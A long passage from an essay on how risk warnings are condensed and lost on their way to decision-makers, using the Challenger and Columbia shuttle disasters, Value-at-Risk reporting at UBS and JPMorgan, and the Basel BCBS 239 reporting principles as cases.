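Tufte's larger claim, that the chart would have stopped the launch, is doubtful for another reason. His scatterplot would have answered the objection that temperature made no difference, but it shows damage, which the managers had accepted for years. Kilminster already conceded on his page that more gas might get past the primary ring, but argued that the joint would hold anyway. To rebut him, the engineers needed evidence that cold could make both rings fail.

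Thiokol had bench-test data from June 1985 on how temperature affected the O-rings. At 100°F, an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as a simulated joint opened. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the technicians stopped the test. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall that August, with an assurance that it had "no reason to suspect that the primary seal would ever fail".

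### How damage became acceptable

The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. When the second shuttle flight returned in 1981, one O-ring had lost 0.053 inches to burning. Marshall blamed the putty and kept flying. By 1984 engineers had calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at worst, and had shown in the laboratory that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. They recommended flying based on that margin of about 5%.

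In April 1985 an O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, although the latest model had predicted at most 0.070, and the ring behind it burned too. Marshall imposed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it six times in a row, the last time for Challenger.

Summaries became more reassuring as they were shortened for higher levels of management. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page Level III briefing warned that low temperature made blow-by more likely, but called the condition acceptable. Marshall cut the briefing to one chart for Level I. The chart left out temperature and called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy," although since 1982 NASA had classified the joint as having no redundancy.

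The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, each time the joint did something unexpected, people at Marshall and Thiokol analysed it, found a reason to accept it, and treated the new level of damage as normal when they judged the next flight. She argued that they were not knowingly breaking rules to meet a schedule. By January 1986, an engineer who objected to blow-by was objecting to something his own company had repeatedly certified as safe. Vaughan's account explains the demand for hard numbers better than Tufte's does, but it is weaker at explaining why Boisjoly and Thompson, who had worked in the same culture, still saw the danger.

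Feynman, a member of the commission, had made a similar point, calling the reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette" in which each safe flight became an argument for lowering the standard on the next. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers expected to lose a shuttle on roughly 1 flight in 100, while management's estimate was 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was about 22% by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by management's. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, the second being Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68.

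A gap that wide is hard to attribute to a single teleconference. Dunar and Waring go further, arguing that the commission was wrong to blame the accident mainly on poor communication and management at Marshall. They say Marshall's managers had studied the joint, sincerely concluded that it was safe, and told their superiors so. Their history relies heavily on the recollections of people the commission had criticised, but the record supports part of their argument. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of erosion. They warned that the lack of a good secondary seal was "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but headquarters continued the flights.

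But Dunar and Waring themselves report that Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete from that briefing a sentence saying that lower temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Headquarters therefore knew it was accepting burned O-rings, but not that cold made them more dangerous. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's executives understood their engineers and overruled them, while Aldrich and Moore never heard of the dispute. Better communication might have helped Aldrich and Moore, but the engineers had already made their argument to Thiokol's executives in person, with photographs.

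The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol's contract was up for renewal that month, and NASA had just invited rival companies to bid for part of the work. Dunar and Waring quote an earlier article by Vaughan on the contract's incentives. Thiokol could earn a fee of up to 14% of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, and up to 1% for safety. It would pay a large penalty if a shuttle was lost, but none for a burned O-ring.

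## The Columbia foam-strike briefing

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers spent much of the 16-day flight assessing the damage, and concluded that their analysis showed no danger to the crew. On 1 February, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its leading edge. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

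NASA taped the managers' meetings during the flight, so the record is better than the one for the Challenger teleconference. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints a transcript, e-mails, console logs and slides, which show how the finding changed as it moved up the management chain.

### How foam became a maintenance problem

NASA's original specification barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. The heat-resistant tiles under the shuttle were so fragile that a light press of a thumbnail could mark them. But photographs show that the tank shed foam on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images, and shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. Technicians repaired the tiles, and with each safe landing managers grew more used to treating foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair job before the next flight.

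NASA had one serious warning in 1988, when debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The mission's commander later said that hot gas might have burned through if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to lie under the missing tile.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand near the point where the shuttle joined the tank. The left ramp lost foam on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had good pictures. In October 2002, two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, a 240-cubic-inch piece hit a booster. Photo analysts wanted NASA to class this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers instead asked for a report, and its deadline was postponed until after Columbia's flight.

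At a review on 31 October, the tank's project manager presented slides concluding that the tank was "safe to fly with no new concerns (and no added risk)". One line gave the probability of losing foam as "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The board noted that it would have been equally accurate to call the probability just as high. Two other lines wrongly implied that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area.

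Linda Ham, who would chair the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight, was at that review. Neither she nor her boss questioned the rationale at the time. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, she reread the slides and wrote to him, "Rationale was lousy then and still is".

### A model built for small debris

Photo analysts spotted the strike the day after launch. Over the holiday weekend, Boeing engineers estimated that the foam measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches, and that it had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second. They then used Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile.

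Engineers had tested Crater with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The larger estimate for Columbia's foam was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the size of the largest piece tested. Investigators later settled on about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the size.

For a given speed and materials, the depth of damage in Crater is proportional to d × (L/d)^0.45, where L is the length of the debris and d is its diameter. By that formula, a piece 20 inches long and 6 inches across should go about six times as deep as one 3 inches long and 1 inch across. But the equation's stated range stopped at a diameter of 2 inches, and nobody knew whether it still worked at 6 inches.

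Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, which could have exposed the shuttle's aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overpredicted damage in tests and did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both reasons were sound for small debris, but neither showed what a piece hundreds of times larger would do. The analyst who ran the model had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but did not consult Boeing's more experienced team in California.

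The engineers took a similar approach to the wing's leading edge, whose panels were made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a different material from the tiles. A model based on tests with ice predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and one possible path had the foam hitting at 21 degrees. The engineers absorbed this uncertainty before anyone had made a slide. They judged that foam would not penetrate at that angle because it is less dense than ice, and they concentrated on the tiles.

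### Three requests for pictures

The engineers could not tell exactly where the foam had hit, so NASA staff and contractors made three requests for pictures of the wing from military telescopes or satellites. The photo analysts made the first on 17 January, and a contractor's manager made the second by phone on 21 January. Later that day Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, which was studying the strike, e-mailed the third to engineering managers. He warned that without better images the answers could range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", and asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

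By the morning of 22 January, two managers had approached the Defense Department for pictures. When Ham found out, she asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. They all said no, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that its members wanted pictures. According to notes that the investigators obtained, she said that NASA could do nothing even if the pictures showed damage. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be.

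The team took this as a refusal. A contractor's manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", but the engineers needed the pictures to show how serious the damage was. As at Challenger, managers expected engineers to prove there was a danger. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The team also considered a slide about the pictures for its final briefing, then dropped the idea.

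### The Boeing slide

At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the team briefed Don McCormack, manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, which supplied engineering advice during flights. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The team had shortened the briefing considerably to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. The presenters covered five damage scenarios and stressed how uncertain the analysis was, but concluded that it did not show a threat to the flight.

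One slide became famous after the accident, when Edward Tufte, who had criticised the Challenger charts, analysed it for a box in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report. The slide had 11 short sentences, counting the title, arranged in six levels of headings, bullets and dashes. It used "SOFI" to mean spray-on foam insulation.

| On the slide, from top to bottom | In plain words |
|---|---|
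| "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | In tests with small pieces, Crater predicted too much damage |
| A line listing the test data | The engineers looked at foam-on-tile tests and some newer data |
| "Crater overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly" | The title again, with a little more detail |
| Two lines about speed | Whether foam breaks the coating depends on its speed and size; for 3 cubic inches, the speed is about 200 feet per second |
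| A line about "significant energy" | Soft foam has to hit hard to break the coating |
| "Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | Big, fast foam can get through |
| "once tile is penetrated SOFI can cause significant damage" | Foam that gets through can do serious harm |
| "Minor variations in total energy" can cause "significant tile damage" | After that, hitting slightly harder can do much more harm |
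| "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" | Nobody has tested anything like this strike |
| "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test" | The foam may be 640 times the size of the test pieces |

In the slide's title, "conservatism" describes how Crater performed in tests on small pieces, but a busy reader could take it to mean that the engineers had made a cautious estimate of the damage to Columbia. The slide omits Crater's prediction that the damage to Columbia would go deeper than the tile. Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

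"Significant" and "significantly" appear five times. In the line about Crater's predictions, the word means an error that engineers could measure in tests. In the lines about damage, it could mean enough to destroy the shuttle, and in the line about the test database it means a 640-fold difference. The reader has to work out that "it" in "it is possible" refers to damage to the tiles. The most important fact comes last, and the reader has to divide 1,920 by 3 to see how large the difference is.

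The line about 200 feet per second would also have been more useful next to the speed of Columbia's foam. At the top of the estimated range, 750 feet per second and an angle of 20 degrees, the foam's speed straight into the tile would have been about 260 feet per second (750 × sin 20°), fast enough for even a small test piece to break the coating.

The same message could fit in two sentences:

> Crater predicts that the foam went right through the tile. It overestimated the damage in tests, but this foam may be 640 times larger than any test piece, so we cannot rule out a burn-through without pictures of the wing.

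To write this plain version, the team would have had to admit that its analysis could not support a conclusion either way. The engineers had persuaded themselves to discount Crater's prediction, and the slide's title reflected that judgment. On 26 January, after the last scenario was complete, Rocha wrote that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The next day a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed, and they all did, although most of the structural engineers still wanted pictures.

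Commenters on a web page by Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, raised a related objection. Karl Keller, a communications consultant, argued that the unclear wording and faulty logic would have been just as bad in a word-processed document.

### From 40 minutes to three

An hour after the briefing, McCormack summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. Earlier in the meeting, another manager had reported telling the crew there were "no concerns" about the strike.

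McCormack called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and mentioned that one scenario was unfinished. Then, "kind of just jumping to the conclusion", he said the foam might have damaged the tiles significantly, but the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Ham asked whether that meant only replacing tiles, and he agreed. When he mentioned that a whole tile could be missing, she asked whether it was still only a turnaround issue, and he agreed again. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert, said he saw no danger, and Ham repeated the conclusion for some people on the phone who could not hear him. Nobody asked a technical question, and the foam does not appear in the official minutes.

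The transcript suggests that McCormack passed on some of the uncertainties when he condensed the briefing, although the investigators wrote, in a passage that Tufte quotes, that the uncertainties "dropped out of the information chain." McCormack said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, where it had hit and at what angle. But he did not say that the engineers had used Crater far outside its tests, which was more serious because his reassurance depended on the model.

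The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how findings get "rolled-up", or shortened and simplified, as they rise through a hierarchy, until weak warnings may disappear. Its main example was the October foam strike, which managers did not discuss at Columbia's readiness review. This also happened during the flight, when within a week a prediction of damage deeper than the tile became a conclusion that there would be no burn-through, then a turnaround issue, and was finally left out of the minutes.

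Ham had largely made up her mind before the briefing. On 21 January she had told the same group that the foam was "not really a factor during the flight" because there was little anyone could do about it. Investigators who listened to the tapes noticed a "rush" to a conclusion she had already reached. Managers had also relied on Schomburg's repeated assurances that any damage would be a maintenance matter, although his expertise was in tiles, not carbon panels.

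Meanwhile, engineers at two NASA centres were e-mailing each other about whether Columbia could land if heat had damaged its tyres. One of them, Robert Daugherty, and a colleague at first ruled out simulating a landing with two flat tyres because nobody had formally asked for it. They then planned to do it after hours because astronauts were training in the simulator. Daugherty ran the simulations and sent his favourable results to a wider group than his worst ones. He asked a colleague whether people were "just relegated to crossing their fingers". None of these e-mails reached the Mission Management Team.

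### What a better slide could have changed

The Mission Management Team did not see the slide at its meeting, so a better slide could have influenced the team only through McCormack's summary. It might well have done so. McCormack skipped to the briefing's conclusion, and if that had been that the engineers could not rule out a burn-through, he would probably have repeated it. Ham would then have found it harder to call the strike a turnaround issue.

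But she already had a written warning. On 22 January she asked whether she could say that foam was too light to cause any damage that threatened a flight. Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration, began his reply with "NO". He explained that foam damage could cause part of the shuttle to fail during re-entry, and listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. His warning was about foam in general, not this strike, but it was much clearer than the Boeing slide. The next day, a flight director reported that the shuttle programme still did not want outside pictures.

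Tufte's notes on the slide also attribute the loss of Columbia to damaged tiles. The hole was in a carbon panel, which the slide did not cover, so even a perfect slide would have described the wrong part of the wing. A better slide could still have helped if it had led managers to get pictures. Design Observer (2003) complained that Tufte "again wants to blame bad information design". That criticism seems largely fair for the decisions made during the flight.

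A good slide on 24 January would also probably have come too late for a rescue. At the board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if a spacewalk on 20 January had revealed the damage. The crew could have stretched their supplies until 15 February, when they would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air. Technicians working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready to launch by 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have crossed over by spacewalk. The board considered this rescue "challenging but feasible", but it required everything to go right and would have exposed a second crew to the same foam problem. Columbia's crew could also have tried to plug the hole with scraps of metal and a bag of water that would freeze in place, but NASA rated this "high risk".

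The board thought a rescue was conceivable only if managers had been certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. The Boeing briefing took place on the ninth day. NASA's plan allowed about 20 days to prepare Atlantis, so if the briefing had led to an inspection that confirmed the damage the next day, the launch would have slipped to about 14 February. That would have left at most a day before the canisters ran out, and probably less, because the crew would have used them at the normal rate for several more days.

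Tufte later claimed more broadly, in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, that better analysis and decisions during the flight might have led to a rescue attempt. The timeline supports this for the first few days. The photo analysts asked for pictures on 17 January, early enough to meet the deadline. The manager they asked agreed to look into it but did not call the Defense Department until 22 January.

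## Value-at-Risk in reports to bank boards

Executives and directors at large banks rely partly on Value-at-Risk (VaR), a summary of risk that staff calculate every trading day. VaR is the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $100 million, its model estimates a 1% chance of losing more than that over the next day.

### How banks calculate VaR

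To calculate VaR, analysts need to know how likely the bank's whole collection of trades is to gain or lose various amounts. The French magazine Banque (1997) described two main approaches.

In the historical approach, analysts take today's positions and work out what they would have gained or lost on each day of some past period. With 500 days of history they get 500 results, and the 99% VaR is roughly the fifth-worst. If those 500 days were calm, the VaR will be low, however risky the positions are.

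In the probabilistic approach, analysts model how prices move at random. They might assume that daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $43 million. The 99% VaR is then 2.33 times the standard deviation, or $100 million, and the 95% VaR is 1.64 times the standard deviation, or about $71 million. A reader who does not know which percentage the bank uses therefore cannot interpret the figure. Real markets have many more extreme days than a bell curve predicts.

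### Why banks wanted one figure

By the usual account, J.P. Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a one-page report each afternoon on how much the whole bank might lose over the next day. Bond dealers measured risk by sensitivity to interest rates, while currency dealers measured it by the size of their positions, so nobody could add the two together. Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It's Time to Kill VaR* (2012) describes the goal as a single figure, such as a 95% chance of losing no more than $300 million in the next 24 hours. Producing that figure took seven years of refinements.

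A common measure also let executives compare traders in different markets and set a limit for each. GlobalCapital's *Limitations Of Value At Risk & Introducing Conditional VaR* traces the method to derivatives dealers in the 1980s and early 1990s. J.P. Morgan published its own version for free in 1994.

Regulators then built VaR into their rules. In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, agreed to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. The models had to estimate a 99% VaR over ten days, and banks generally had to hold capital of at least three times their recent average VaR. In the United States, rules adopted in January 1997 required financial firms and large public companies to disclose their market risks. GlobalCapital's *VAR* credits these rules with much of the attention VaR was getting.

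The Basel rules gave banks a reason to want a low VaR figure. If a new model cut a bank's average ten-day VaR by $10 million, the bank could hold $30 million less capital without selling anything.

### The worst 1%

A bank with an accurate 99% VaR of $100 million should expect to lose more than $100 million on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. If the days are independent, it has a 92% chance of at least one such loss. VaR does not measure how large these losses will be. Two portfolios could have the same VaR even though one might lose $110 million on its worst days and the other $5 billion.

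People often describe VaR as the most a bank could lose, even in the specialist press. *JP Morgan logs two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes it as an estimate of "the largest potential daily trading loss", while reporting that the bank lost 262% of its VaR on one day in late 2024.

VaR can also make a safer portfolio look more dangerous. Suppose a bond has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Its VaR at the 95% level is 0, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. If a bank holds two such bonds from unrelated companies, the chance that neither loses is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so the chance of losing at least 100 is 7.84%. That is above 5%, so the VaR of the pair is 100.

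Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, handles this better. For one bond, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is 80. For the pair, the worst 5% are the 0.16% of cases in which both bonds fail and another 4.84% in which one fails, so the average loss is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) ÷ 5, or about 103.

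| Holding | 95% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 80 |
| Two bonds from unrelated companies | 100 | 103 |
| Two bonds from the same company | 0 | 160 |

The last row assumes that the two bonds always fail together. A trader with a VaR limit of 50 could hold this pair but not the diversified one, even though this pair has a 4% chance of losing 200 and the diversified pair has only a 0.16% chance. An executive who saw only the VaR would think the trader had taken no risk.

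### UBS and the 2007 losses

In 2007 and early 2008, banks lost heavily on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle debts and sell the right to repayment in slices. The "super-senior" slice is the last to take losses, and many banks treated it as almost riskless. The Swiss bank UBS wrote down $37.4 billion in nine months, the most of any bank at that point, according to AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008).

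In an April 2008 report to its shareholders, UBS explained what had gone wrong. Its investment bank had relied on VaR to manage risk, which UBS called "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, another Risk.net article. Senior managers had not demanded risk assessments from the teams that dealt in subprime mortgages. Those teams were asking for higher risk limits in 2007, while the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime.

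UBS's super-senior holdings added little to its VaR. The bank insured many of them, but the insurance typically covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses, because past prices suggested that would be enough. Its risk system then treated these holdings as fully hedged and counted them as zero in VaR. If a holding worth $100 million with 4% cover fell by 30%, UBS would lose $26 million.

A better-informed reader could have asked how large the holdings were before hedging. UBS's risk controllers did not press the question either. The bank admitted that they had failed to sufficiently "challenge" the CDO desk as its subprime holdings grew, Lanka Business Online reported.

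UBS described its own failures in the report, with help from outside lawyers, so it had some interest in blaming its methods rather than its people. As a partial outside check, the accounting firm KPMG compared the report with a fuller one that UBS had given the Swiss regulator and judged it a reasonable summary, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*.

Supervisors from five countries reached similar conclusions about a wider group of firms in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), which covered 11 of the largest banks and securities firms. Some had kept super-senior holdings far larger than their understanding of the risks justified. Firms that avoided losses on such holdings used many different risk measures, changed their assumptions quickly as markets moved, and relied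 more on scenarios. The supervisors warned that these were judgments about a small sample, made before the crisis was over. Well-managed firms may also have been better at many things, including choosing risk measures.

A year later, Britain's financial regulator, the FSA, criticised VaR more directly in a section of *The Turner Review* (2009) called "Misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". The review objected that many models used only about a year of data, which made risk look lowest after a calm period, and that many assumed a bell curve. VaR also treated each bank in isolation, so it missed the danger that many banks would try to sell the same assets at once. The FSA thought the complex mathematics had made it harder for boards to exercise judgment and had falsely reassured them that they could ignore plainer warnings such as rapid growth.

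RiskMetrics Group (2009), a company that grew out of J.P. Morgan's VaR work and sold risk software, replied that some of these were the wrong reasons to abandon VaR. It argued that VaR should prove useful wherever a short-term measure of risk is appropriate. This seems reasonable for currencies, which a bank can usually sell within the day, but VaR is little help with a CDO that nobody will buy.

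### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2012 its London traders lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, a member of the London team, the London Whale because the bets were so large. In March 2013 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

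In January the CIO exceeded its VaR limit, and its trades pushed the whole bank over the bank's own limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit by e-mail. The CIO had a new model almost ready, and when it took effect at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell by about half. This ended the breach without the traders having to sell anything, and they kept buying.

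On 13 April the bank reported a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the CIO. It did not mention the new model, as GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* points out. Once the size of the losses became clear, the bank recalculated the figure with the old model and got $129 million. Nor would a comparison with the previous year have alerted a careful reader, because the two models gave the same result for early 2011:

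| CIO's reported VaR | First quarter of 2011 | First quarter of 2012 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | $60 million | $67 million | 12% |
| Old model | $60 million | $129 million | 115% |

The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One spreadsheet was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum instead. Since the sum is twice the average, every relative change it calculated was half as large as it should have been. If a rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1%, for example, the spreadsheet gave a relative change of 4.8% (0.1 ÷ 2.1) instead of 9.5% (0.1 ÷ 1.05).

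Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports the bank's finding that the error lowered VaR. The bank could not tell by how much, or whether the error affected every instrument, so the error may explain only part of the drop. The trades lost the money, and the error helped to hide how risky they were. The podcast Dear Analyst, which quotes the bank's report at length, therefore overstates the spreadsheet's role when it refers to a "$6.2B Excel error". The bank discovered the error only after deciding to stop using the model.

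Besides VaR, the bank calculated a Comprehensive Risk Measure, an estimate of how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad conditions. In February 2012 the estimate was $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss. According to the Senate investigators, a CIO risk manager said the results looked like "garbage". The investigators also counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels between January and April. The supervisors' advice to use many risk measures would not have been enough, because JPMorgan already had several and its staff explained them away.

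The public record shows more about what the directors were not told than about what they were told. In July 2012, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the CIO's "escalation" of problems in the first quarter poor. The board then reviewed its own part in the affair. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) lists the review's recommendations, which included clearer presentations to the directors' Risk Policy Committee and more systematic reports to the committee on how the bank approved models and responded to breaches of important limits. Both kinds of report would have been useful in January 2012. The bank noted that it was already following some of the recommendations, so the list does not prove that the committee had heard nothing.

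In September 2013, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that senior managers at JPMorgan had learned of serious problems with how the Chief Investment Office valued its trades, but had not promptly told the board's audit committee before the bank filed its first-quarter accounts in May 2012. JPMorgan admitted the facts and paid the commission $200 million.

### The case for keeping VaR

VaR did give an early warning in the London Whale case. Under the old model, VaR rose sharply and the CIO broke its limit in January, before most of the losses. The bank responded by changing the model. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* reports that by 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth VaR model for the portfolio since January 2012.

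Philippe Jorion, a finance professor, and Nassim Taleb, then a derivatives trader, argued over VaR in 1997. Jorion saw it as a useful estimate of ordinary losses that was never meant to describe the worst case. To calculate it, a bank has to gather its positions in one place and price each one every day, which is worth doing even if the final figure is rough.

Taleb thought a rough figure could be worse than none. In the interview that started the exchange, he compared VaR to a faulty altimeter. A pilot with no altimeter will look out of the window, but one who trusts a faulty altimeter will crash. In *Against Value-at-Risk*, Taleb (1997) wrote that he and Jorion agreed on many core points and differed mainly on what to do about VaR. Jorion wanted to supplement it with other methods, whereas Taleb wanted to suspend it as "potentially dangerous malpractice".

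Jorion and Taleb disagree partly about how directors respond to VaR. Jorion is right that directors are better off with it if they treat it as one measure among several, but Taleb is right if the figure makes them stop asking questions. UBS fits Taleb's description fairly well, but the risk managers at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had other measures and ignored those as well.

Outsiders can check VaR, an advantage few other summaries share. In backtesting, a bank compares each day's result with the previous day's VaR and counts the days on which its loss exceeded that VaR. Under the 1996 rules, a bank with up to four such days in 250 keeps the lowest capital multiplier. The multiplier rises from the fifth such day onwards, and ten or more are a sign that the model is wrong.

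*Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs* reports that JPMorgan lost more than its VaR on two of 65 trading days in the second quarter of 2025. That brought its total to six such losses in nine months, when an accurate model would be expected to have about two. Under the regulatory formula, these breaches automatically raised the bank's capital requirement. Nobody could have checked the verdict that Columbia's foam strike was a "turnaround issue" against the outcome in this way until the shuttle reentered the atmosphere.

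The check is fairly weak, though. If a model underestimates risk so that losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days instead of 1%, it still has a 44% chance of staying within four exceptions in a year. The count also ignores the size of each loss. At the end of 2024, JPMorgan lost 108% of its VaR on one day and 262% on another, and each counted as one exception.

### The change to expected shortfall

In 2016 the Basel Committee decided to replace 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall in banks' capital models, as part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. It chose 97.5% because the two measures are nearly equal when losses follow a bell curve, at 2.33 standard deviations for the VaR and 2.34 for the expected shortfall.

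VaR and expected shortfall differ when a portfolio can suffer rare but enormous losses. Suppose a trade has a 0.5% chance of losing $500 million tomorrow and otherwise breaks even. Its 99% VaR is zero. Its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, is $100 million, because the $500 million loss occurs in a fifth of those cases. A trader can therefore no longer hide this risk beyond the 99% mark. But a trade that lost exactly $100 million in each of the worst 2.5% of cases would have the same expected shortfall, so a director who sees only that figure still cannot tell how bad the worst day might be.

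Expected shortfall is also harder to backtest than VaR. The worst 2.5% of a 250-day year is about six days. If a bank loses $100 million on five of them and $1 billion on the sixth, the average loss is $250 million. Without the sixth day, it is $100 million. A forecast of $150 million would therefore look far too low with that day included and rather too high without it. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that no scoring rule can reliably identify the best forecaster from expected shortfall forecasts alone, although later work found that a rule can do so if it scores VaR at the same time.

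The Basel Committee chose to base capital on expected shortfall but keep backtesting VaR. A trading desk loses permission to use its own model if, within a year, its losses exceed its 99% VaR on more than 12 days or its 97.5% VaR on more than 30. An accurate model would average about 2.5 and 6 such days a year, respectively. A desk could pass both tests while badly underestimating its largest losses, which expected shortfall was supposed to capture.

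Ten years later, many large banks have not made the change. Canada, Japan and Switzerland already apply the new rules. The European Union's version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, after repeated delays. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed it for the last time its powers allowed. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, asked for more time in *Striking A Pragmatic Balance On EU Market Risk Capital* (2026). In June 2026 the Commission kept the date but added a multiplier that, according to the banking lobby group AFME (2026), will offset any rise in capital requirements until the end of 2029. The Commission expected other major jurisdictions to delay and did not want to put EU banks at a disadvantage, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026).

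Britain also plans to start in January 2027, but IFR reports that the country's regulator has proposed delaying the part that covers banks' own models, which uses expected shortfall, until 2028. In the United States, regulators were still preparing a revised proposal at the start of 2026, and JPMorgan's capital requirement still depends on its VaR.

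## What supervisors found in banks' risk reports

At UBS and JPMorgan, models and a spreadsheet made large risks look small. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not even add up their risks quickly enough to act on the total.

Suppose three subsidiaries of a bank each lend €400 million to the same property developer, and each spells the developer's name differently. The bank's limit for one borrower is €500 million, so every loan looks acceptable, although the group has lent €1.2 billion. If the developer runs into trouble, an executive who asks for the total has to wait while staff match the names by hand.

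This weakness prompted the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), 14 standards that bankers usually call BCBS 239, after the document's number. The Committee feared that banks would put off expensive repairs as memories of the crisis faded, so it gave the largest international banks until January 2016 to comply.

The first two principles cover governance and computer systems. Principles 3 to 6 cover the data, which should be accurate, complete, up to date and adaptable to new questions. Principles 7 to 11 cover the reports that executives and directors read. The last three cover how supervisors should check compliance, respond to failures and cooperate across borders.

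### The five principles on reporting

Principle 7 is accuracy. Staff should reconcile each report with the data behind it, check for implausible figures, and explain any errors they find. The Basel Committee accepts that many figures, such as model results, are approximations, but asks banks to decide how reliable they need to be. An omission or error counts as material if it could influence a reader's decision about risk. This is close to Blackwell's condition for a summary that loses nothing. But a manager has to guess what would change the board's mind, and the battery manager who left out the missing test at −20 °C could have guessed wrong in good faith.

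**Comprehensiveness** means that reports cover every significant kind of risk and compare each with the bank's limits. They should also include forecasts and stress tests (estimates of how the bank would fare in a crisis). Where appropriate, they should recommend action, and they should update the board on measures it has already agreed. A good paper on the property developer would show the €1.2 billion next to the €500 million limit, estimate the loss if property prices fell, and propose a way to reduce the loans.

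Under the principle on **clarity and usefulness**, reports should be concise and easy to understand but still contain enough information for a decision. The Committee expects figures to be more condensed in reports to the top of a bank, so it wants those reports to include more interpretation in words. Managers then have more room for uncertainty absorption, because the board depends on their interpretation of figures it does not see.

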